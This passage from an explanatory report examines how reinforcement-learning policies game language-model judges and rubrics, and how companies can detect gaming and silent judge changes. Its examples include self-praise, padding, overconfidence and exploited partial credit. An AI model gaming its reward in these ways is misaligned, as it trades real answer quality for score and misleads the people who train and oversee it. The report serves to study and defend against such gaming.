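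A separate test, HealthBench, supports the panel's verdict. It uses health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained under GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their scores give 19%). The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Even the gamed policy ended up better than it began. This is possible because the rate describes only the newest credits, not all the work.

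The exploitation rate can also rise when the policy has found no new weakness in the judge. Some criteria gain and lose credit as the policy's wording varies, and each time a criterion regains credit, that counts as a new credit. When real improvement slows, these regained credits make up a larger share of the new credits, which may raise the rate.

The panel isn't clearly a better judge than GPT-OSS-120B either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with experts' pass/fail marks on answers from two older models, scoring agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect. The panel's unanimous verdict and GPT-OSS-120B each scored about 80 in both subjects. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be cases where the training judge was right and the panel was too strict. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, only four to six points lower, yet training against it went much worse. A small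 difference in accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up in training.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes, more reassuringly, that training can withstand a judge's errors. In its experiments, policies trained against various language-model judges, and more expensive judges then scored the results. It concedes that this check doesn't rule out biases the judges share. The findings may also be compatible, because scattered errors tend to average out over many batches, while a consistent error pushes training in the same direction every time.

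### What the judges credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model then sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented.

| Type of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion with several parts | The criterion asks for bleeding signs and missed-dose advice, and the answer gives only the signs | 36.0% |
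| The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | The criterion asks why ibuprofen is risky, and the answer only says to avoid it | 34.6% |
| The judge accepts something related or merely on the topic | The criterion asks for a warning about black stools, and the answer mentions an upset stomach | 29.4% |

The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one required part and overlooking another, even though the instructions required the judge to withhold credit if any part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. The mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

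In an example from Fan and Yoon, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

They also tested whether the judges' credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited originally, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When they instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, as a control, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively. The required content made some difference, but less than it should have under the rubric. GPT-5.5 may have left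 traces of that content in some answers, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

Before training, a company could run the same test on its own judge by deleting the missed-dose advice from some good answers and counting how often the judge still passes them. It could also reword answers without changing their content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a policy trained against a model that scored each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

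### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a test environment called CHERRL. The reward was a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular layout. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus instead.

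They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, answering health questions and following instructions. In six of the eight runs, the policy adopted the feature, and the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. Gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

To explain the variation, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any gaming. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

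| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Gaming starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature the judge favored was more common in good answers. A likely reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did nothing to make it good. Six runs with one small model can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, the first biases a policy exploits will also be the hardest to notice, because they look like ordinary features of good work.

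The late discoveries did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised that to 47.4. The policy that had learned to praise its own answers scored only 36.1.

The planted bonus was large, since the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success at the task. The link between the odds ratio and the timing held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. The ordinary score came from a model judge whose own biases are unknown, so these runs show when the policy exploits the planted bias but not whether it also exploits the judge's own biases.

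### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also get worse while earning every credit fairly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained under the stronger judge with answers from the model it started from. The panel judges preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. The ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, suggest why.

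| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. Training against these rubrics lengthened the policy's average answer from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and raised the share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met from 26% to 60%. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more wrong ones, but meeting more of the presence criteria wasn't linked to a higher proportion of wrong claims.

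The judges without a rubric were still prompted to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. This pushed them away from the answers the rubric favoured. On HealthBench questions, the same comparison gave a much smaller drop in overall quality, from 4.64 to 4.41. No patients or doctors chose between the two sets of answers, so the size of the real decline is uncertain. But the conflict does show that a correct judge can't make up for what a rubric omits, and that fixing the omission requires changing the rubric.

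### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or close to the final checkpoint. The panel's score is a better guide, but it requires running three expensive judges at every checkpoint.

They therefore devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how close the policy has come to writing unaided what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. Seeing the rubric often lets a policy write a much better answer. In medicine, the panel gave the original model's answers 0.25 when the model saw only the question and 0.75 when it also saw the rubric. Training never raised the score of answers written without the rubric above 0.38.

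At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it. The gap is

Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose that ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, so Δ is −0.5. If training raises the second figure to −1.1, Δ rises to −0.2, because the policy has become more likely to write such answers unprompted. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric no longer made any difference.

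In each of the four main runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Under GPT-4o-mini, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at that peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score was highest. Training for too long therefore did not lower the panel's score by much in these runs.

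The measure tracks progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so if the rubric rewards padding, the gap can keep closing as the policy learns to pad. It therefore doesn't protect against the decline that the judges reported when they marked without a rubric.

An AI agent can also read the training logs to look for gaming. Wang and colleagues built one that compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the policy may have learned, and searches for the step where it took hold. The agent had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the planted bias. Its better version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because a shortcut such as a blessing looks harmless until one sees how common it has become. Because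 all six runs contained gaming, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make gaming less rewarding. Under Rubric Dropout, the training program ignores a new random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step, typically 30% to 50% of them, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same selection for every answer in a GRPO group so that their scores are comparable. Tests still use the full rubric.

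Dropping criteria makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on a single criterion, without changing which answers training favours on average. At 50% dropout, an answer that leads its group by four points on one criterion and an answer that leads by one point on each of four both lead by two points on average. But the first leads by either four points or none, while the second leads by one to three points about 88% of the time. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore brings a less steady reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

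The table gives the reference score for the 8-billion-parameter policy with no dropout and with 50% dropout.

| | Best score, no dropout | Best score, dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The late average covers steps 400 to 600. Dropout barely raised the peak and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. A company that can afford a reference judge would gain more by stopping near the peak, so dropout is most useful to a company that can't tell where the peak is. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to cover what mattered.

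The medical gains may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran the medical training twice at 50% dropout with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The late average was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one of the two runs showed a gain. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from only one run with dropout and one without.

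Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. Late reference scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout, but the largest gain was measured against the worse of the two runs above.

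They also tested the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. The late average in medicine was 27.0%, lower than with no change. Criteria on which answers differ may be the ones the policy is starting to game, so extra weight on them could speed up the gaming.

### Testing a repair

When a company finds that its judge overrates long answers, the natural fix is to penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the policy may then exploit a different bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, running each setting four times. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell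 from 0.56 to 0.41. The penalty caused both of these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels without it.

Companies commonly check a repair by scoring a fixed audit set of existing answers before and after the change. This can show whether the judge itself has changed, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that it can't certify that the repair will work in training. Even a company that knows the true quality of every answer in the set can't use it to tell a real repair from one that moves the policy to another bias, or one that overcorrects and lowers quality.

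This is because the result of training depends on the model the company starts from, which the audit set leaves out. If training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a judge scores careful answers 1, overconfident answers 2 and padded answers 3, while their true qualities are 1, 0 and 0.5. The repair lowers the score for padded answers to 1. Starting model A writes 50% careful and 50% padded answers. Starting model B writes 20% careful, 50% padded and 30% overconfident answers. With β at 1, the rule gives these results.

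| Model and judge | Padded | Overconfident | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original judge | 88% | 0% | 0.56 |
| A, repaired judge | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |
| B, original judge | 78% | 17% | 0.43 |
| B, repaired judge | 33% | 54% | 0.30 |

The repair succeeds for model A. It also reduces padding in model B, but overconfident answers become dominant and quality falls. An audit set with all three kinds of answer would give identical results for both models, because in each case it contains the same answers, with the same quality, the same scores before the repair and the same scores after it. The paper's proof applies this argument to four starting models, each with a different outcome: a clean success, a success that also strengthens another bias, a substitution and an overcorrection.

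The proof shows only that a fixed set can mislead. In principle, the argument doesn't cover an audit set drawn from the company's own starting model, since the company could apply the rule to that set and predict the trained policy's answers. But the answers that training makes common may be so rare in the starting model that the set contains none of them.

A second theorem solves this problem by comparing the answers of a policy trained against the original judge with those of a policy trained against the repaired judge. Two measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart: whether true quality rose, and whether any other unwanted feature became more or less common. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported both. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved, but they couldn't rule out a new bias because they didn't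 track the other features.

The company in the medicines example could do this without two full training runs. It could have the starting model write, say, 16 answers to each question, then keep the original judge's top-scoring answer and the repaired judge's. Specialists would compare the two sets for quality, and the company would also measure length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, the three features Lamparth and colleagues recommend as a minimum. They also advise repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. Even a clean result covers only the measured features, so somebody should also read a sample of the winning answers for other habits.

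## Checking whether the judge itself has changed

Suppose the company in the medicines example rents its judge from an outside provider, and one night the provider replaces the model behind the service without telling the company. The rubric, the prompt and the pass mark stay the same, but the share of answers that get a 5 rises from 28% the day before to 34% the day after. Everything the company had measured about its judge, such as where its boundaries lie and which answers it overrates, describes the old model.

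### How often rented judges change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 language models that ten providers offer through APIs, testing each one every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so they compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. At that rate, a judge has about a 19% chance of changing during a three-month training run.

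The rate of suspected changes varied widely by provider, from none among OpenAI's 19 models to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. No provider confirmed a change. Of those the researchers asked, two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details. Most of the suspected changes (34 of 37) affected models whose parameters anyone can download, so choosing an open model doesn't prevent this if somebody else runs it.

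This test costs about 14 cents a year per model, but only 23% of the models on one large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. It also can't show whether a change affected any marks. Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the set-up behind each reply. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked the fingerprint on every call to its main judge, and warns that without one, a fixed model name can't rule out an unannounced change.

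A company can avoid silent changes by running a frozen judge on its own machines. If it rents one from a provider, it may be forced to replace it. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the twelve essay judges partway through the audit because the provider had classed that model as legacy.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They collected 348 machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions whose weaknesses human reviewers had identified. Old and new versions of three open models then scored the proposals using the same prompt. The proposals and the parameters of each version were fixed, so any difference in scores beyond random variation came from the change of judge.

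They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight it gives to each. The function g turns the total into a mark. A change in the offset b raises or lowers every total, which moves the scale's origin. A change in the balance of the weights reorders some proposals. If g becomes nearly flat, the scores lose resolution because different totals get the same mark.

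In the invented example below, five answers get marks out of 10, and 6 is a pass.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| New, origin moved | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| New, order changed | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| New, resolution lost | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average rises by one mark in all three cases, so a company that tracks only the average can't tell them apart. If the origin has moved, raising the pass mark to 7 restores the old result, in which D and E pass. If the order has changed, a pass mark of 7 passes C and E, and no pass mark would pass D without also passing C. The company then has to use one judge for everything it wants to compare. If the judge has lost resolution, all five answers pass at 6 and all five fail at 7, so the company shouldn't use that judge for this work.

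Each of the three model pairs mainly showed one of these failures. In the table, agreement in order is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two judges rank everything identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Old and new judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Agreement in order | Share of the top 30% replaced | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | Origin |
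| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 0.51 | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | Resolution |

Two clear shifts towards leniency are enough to refute the idea that newer judges are always harsher.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly between versions, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The new version may well be a better judge, since its scores followed the human reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than those of any other judge in the study (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35). But even a better judge can produce scores that aren't comparable with the old ones.

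The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The top 30% of the 300 proposals has 90 places, but only about 21 proposals had a different score, so tied proposals filled at least 69 of the places. Choosing all 90 at random would replace 70% of any earlier list on average, not much more than the 59% that changed. The 59% is less reliable than the 93% because it depends on how the program breaks ties. Another calculation in the same paper gives turnovers of 34% to 52% for the three pairs, with Mistral apparently at 34%. The old Mistral judge was also inconsistent, and 38% of its top 30% changed when it scored the pool again.

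The new Mistral judge still wrote a different assessment of each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, its counts separated sound proposals from flawed ones. It failed when it had to turn an assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in its scores. The judge also worked normally on a set of code reviews, where the most common score made up 31% of its scores.

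### How much recalibration can repair

The usual fix is to have both judges score some of the same work, then fit a formula that converts old scores to new ones. For the Qwen pair, a straight line fitted to 40 ordinary proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap. But the gap varied from one proposal to the next, and even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of that variation. Recalibration can therefore leave many proposals on the wrong side of the pass mark, as with Sunkavalli's essays.

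Calibration works better for averages. If a school had switched judges, the 133-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would have looked like a sudden decline in its students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced this false decline to about zero, give or take 13 points.

The work used for fitting has to cover the whole scale. Zhang and Yang first fitted the Gemma line to 24 proposals, all of which the old judge had scored from 6 to 8. That range was too narrow to establish the slope, and the correction made the average gap more than thirteen times as large.

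They also considered whether the new versions knew more about the research. Giving both versions the same facts about a proposal hardly narrowed the gap, and giving them irrelevant facts narrowed it about as much. This doesn't rule out a difference in knowledge, because a model had extracted the facts and filtered out anything evaluative, which left only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had found.

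### A 200-call audit before switching

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with trusted labels, which a company re-scores to check whether its judge's scoring has changed. (The term is unrelated to the psychological anchoring effect.) Zhang and Yang's anchor set had 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. They propose an audit of about 200 calls on such a set before a new judge scores anything important. The audit covers three questions in this order.

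| Question | Sign of failure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the new scores still separate good work from bad? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second marking | Re-score everything, or keep the old judge |
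| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of pass/fail verdicts differ | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The comparison in the second row matters because a judge's randomness can change how it ranks the same work. When each Qwen version marked the work a second time, 24% to 29% of its top 30% was replaced, so switching versions added only about 12 percentage points to that turnover.

Taken literally, the second question would require re-scoring for all three pairs. The two Qwen versions agreed with each other at 0.61, while each agreed with itself at about 0.7. Yet Zhang and Yang treat Qwen mainly as a case for recalibration. A company using the audit would have to decide beforehand how much reordering it can accept. A company that uses scores to choose the ten best answers can accept much less than one that only reports an average.

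The researchers settled the thresholds after seeing the first results, so they tested them on two more pairs of judges. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model. The audit flagged both pairs for recalibration. The researchers then had the two GPT versions score 220 ordinary proposals. On the proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed on 33% of pass/fail verdicts, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Recalibration reduced that disagreement from 33% to 19%.

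The anchors understated the GPT shift and overstated the Gemma shift, which was 0.30 on the anchors but 0.11 on the ordinary pool. One likely reason for the GPT understatement is that half the anchors were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and work far from the pass mark rarely switches between pass and fail. Anchors can show that a judge has changed, but measuring the size of the change requires work from the ordinary pool.

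An anchor set can be small if the change is large. In Sunkavalli's data, marking the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge would have caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Catching the fifth, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, would have taken about 100 essays. Detecting a shift half as large generally takes four times as many anchors. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 anchors for a judge that works normally, if the set includes both good and bad work.

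### When an upgrade seems to change nothing

An earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), seems more reassuring. It compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of the MiniMax model by how often they matched trusted verdicts in four collections. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy on one adversarial test from 46% to 62%. But no MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next.

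This doesn't contradict the results on research proposals. In three of the four collections, the judge had to choose the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes equally lenient towards both makes the same choice as before. Accuracy also stays the same if a new judge corrects ten of the old one's mistakes and makes ten new ones, even though twenty verdicts have changed. A company that relies on a pass mark therefore can't treat unchanged accuracy as evidence that its scores still mean the same thing.

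A judge's agreement with people often changes when its severity does. Sunkavalli expected severity to shift between versions while agreement stayed level, but found that agreement moved in four of the five version changes. Monitoring agreement on 20 essays would have caught the 133-point Sonnet change 77% of the time. But a drop in agreement doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient, which the company needs to know to correct it.

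Before concluding that the judge has changed, the company should also check the program that reads its scores. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, judges debated their verdicts, and whenever the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't stored the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how often this had happened. If a new judge formats its verdicts differently, a similar error could change the company's scores even when the judgments are the same.

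### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

An audit before switching helps only if the company knows about the switch. Li covers the case where scores fall and nobody knows whether the product or the judge caused the drop.

Li's method sets aside human-labelled anchors, 200 in the main tests, before monitoring begins. After every fifth ordinary answer, the current judge marks one anchor chosen at random. The product may get better or worse, but the anchors stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift their marks systematically. With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for an anchor is

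g = (y − h + 1) / 2

where y is the judge's score and h is the human label. A gap of 0.5 means that they agree, and a higher one means that the judge is more generous. The baseline q is the average gap over all the anchors at the start.

The method then accumulates evidence as if it were gambling. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor it multiplies the stake by

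e = 1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the method chooses using only earlier anchors. A second stake bets on leniency, with q and g swapped. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and the bet is fair, so neither stake tends to grow. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below q and the first stake grows.

Ville's inequality makes this useful for continuous monitoring. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies its stake by 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long it runs or how often anyone checks it. Li's main data have five criteria with two bets on each, so sounding the alarm when any bet reaches 100 times its initial stake keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. In general, the alarm level is 2R/α times the initial stake, for R criteria and an accepted false-alarm rate of α.

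The usual practice is to run a statistical test on the latest marks whenever a new one arrives, and to raise an alarm if the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Each test can raise a false alarm, and twenty independent tests would raise at least one 64% of the time. In Li's simulations, where there were many more tests but they overlapped, this method raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

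### The gap and the verdict in numbers

The company in the medicines example gives each answer one overall mark, so R is 1 and the alarm level for a 10% risk is 20. Marks from 1 to 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the judge and the specialists agree on average at the start, so q is 0.5.

After a silent update, the judge gives a 3 to an anchor that the specialists marked 4. The gap is (0.5 − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. With λ at 1, the stake on strictness is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 1.125. If the new judge takes one mark off half the anchors and leaves the rest unchanged, the stake passes 20 after 26 marked-down anchors, which takes about 52 anchors in all, or 260 ordinary answers.

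Random variation doesn't build up the same way. Marking an anchor one point too high multiplies the stake by 0.875, so an error of one point too low followed by an error of one point too high leaves the stake at 0.98 of its former size.

A separate monitor tracks the quality of the ordinary answers. A cheap judge scores all of them, the main judge scores a sample, and the monitor raises its own alarm when the scores drop. A rule then combines the two alarms, using a waiting period that Li calls the guard window.

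| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | None |
| The anchor alarm goes off alone, before the quality alarm, or within the guard window after it | Judge |
| The quality alarm goes off, and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window | System |

"System" is Li's word for the product, here the policy. Suppose the update happens at answer 1,000. The stricter marks look like a fall in quality and set off the quality alarm at answer 1,100, while the anchor alarm goes off at 1,260. With a guard window of 50 answers, the verdict at 1,150 is "system", and the company might roll back a model that hasn't got worse. With a window of 300, the verdict is "judge". But when the policy really has got worse, the longer window makes the company wait until answer 1,400 to rule out the judge.

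### How well the verdicts held up

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 rated chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300, and ran each condition 60 times. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers later. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. When the test used summaries instead of chatbot answers, the method with 200 anchors detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

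The method never attributed this change to the product, but it mostly couldn't have, because the new judge was more lenient and the quality monitor reacts only to falling scores. Li also ran a harder test with a stricter judge, instructing the original judge to choose the lower mark when undecided between two marks. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more, the window of 300 gave the right verdict in all 120 runs.

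In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for them too, because an alarm based on a changed judge isn't trustworthy and the judge has to be dealt with first. A company that gets this verdict can't assume its product is fine, so it has to recalibrate the judge and check the quality again.

The method was less accurate when only the product had got worse. It gave the right verdict in 41 of 60 runs, missed the decline in 17 and wrongly attributed it to the judge in 2. On the summaries, it was right in 56 of 60 runs. This set-up cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer.

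### What fixed anchors miss

Li's anchors pool all topics, which hides a change confined to one of them. If the medicines judge became one mark stricter only on questions about doses, and a tenth of the anchors concerned doses, the alarm in the example above would go off after about 1,300 answers instead of 260.

The human ratings used as labels can also change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically 23 days apart, without telling them they would see it again. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. But individual researchers were so inconsistent that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from random variation. A single rating by one specialist is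 therefore an unreliable label for an anchor.

In Li's calculation, an outdated label can't set off the alarm by itself, because the same label enters both the baseline and every later gap and so cancels out. But a real alarm can be hard to interpret. Suppose specialists learn of a dangerous drug interaction, and the company tells its judge to fail answers that omit it. The anchors will show that the judge has become stricter, even though the change is an improvement. The company then has to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline.

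Relabelling requires checking whether the raters have changed how they rate. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model on researchers' first ratings and used it to select new ideas for a second round. To check for a change in the raters, they compared ratings of the repeated idea across the two rounds. The new ideas' apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in those ratings.

The most serious limit of fixed anchors is that they can't reveal a policy that games an unchanged judge. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose judge accepts many half-answers, had kept the 100 first-week answers as anchors. The judge would still pass about 32 of them in the last week, even though undeserved passes had risen from 12 to 42 in every 100 new answers.

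An unchanged judge can also become less reliable without any gaming. *PromptOps* (2026) describes fixed judges that agree less with people over time because users behave differently or new kinds of cases arrive. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on answers from one generation of models had trouble with answers from later models.

### Combining anchors with a check on new answers

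To catch these problems, the company needs a more trusted judge to mark a sample of new answers. In the rubric dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues tracked the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues applied the same idea to newly credited criteria in their exploitation rate.

People can also provide the reference. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which at least three people label about 300 new outputs a week. The judge passes the check if its agreement score falls within the range of the human raters' scores. That range widens when the week's sample is hard and people disagree more, so the judge isn't penalised for difficult cases. During a large online trial the judge passed every week, but human reviewers kept finding faults that did not show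 up in the agreement score. Somebody should therefore read some of the outputs even when the judge passes.

A reference judge needs its own anchors, because its provider may also update it. Even if its scores on those anchors are steady, the same trick may have inflated both its scores and the training judge's.

When the anchors are steady but the reference judge disagrees about new answers, the cause could be gaming or a change in the questions. To find out which, the company can have the first-week version of the policy answer the latest questions and have both judges score its answers. If the judges disagree just as much about those answers, the new questions are probably the cause. If they disagree mainly about the current policy's answers, gaming is more likely.

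The table below applies when the training judge's marks have risen and the reference judge has passed its own anchor check.

| Anchors under the current training judge | Reference score on new answers | Likely diagnosis | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same marks as before | Rises | The work has improved, unless one trick fools both judges | Continue, and have specialists read a sample without seeing the scores |
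| Same marks as before | Flat or falling | The policy is gaming the judge, or the questions have changed | Pause training, test the first-week policy on the new questions, and have specialists label the disputed answers |
| Higher marks | Rises | The work has improved, but a more lenient judge exaggerates by how much | Recalibrate, then report the smaller rise |
| Higher marks | Flat or falling | Leniency explains some or all of the rise, and gaming may explain the rest | Put any release on hold, recalibrate, and compare with the reference again |
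| Lower marks | Rises | The work has improved by more than the marks suggest | Recalibrate before deciding that training has stalled |
| Lower marks | Flat or falling | Gaming is likely, because marks rose even though the judge became stricter | Pause training and look for the shortcut in recent high-scoring answers |
| New order, or nearly all the same mark | Any result | The old and new marks aren't comparable | Go back to the old judge, or have one working judge re-mark both old and new answers |

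## Revising the reward model or rubric as the policy improves

A judge can pass every check for change and still need revising, because the policy it scores changes during training. The policy starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and it learns to meet criteria that once separated good answers from bad ones. Revising the judge can make its scores useful for training again, but it also changes what the scores mean.

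### How a steady judge stops teaching

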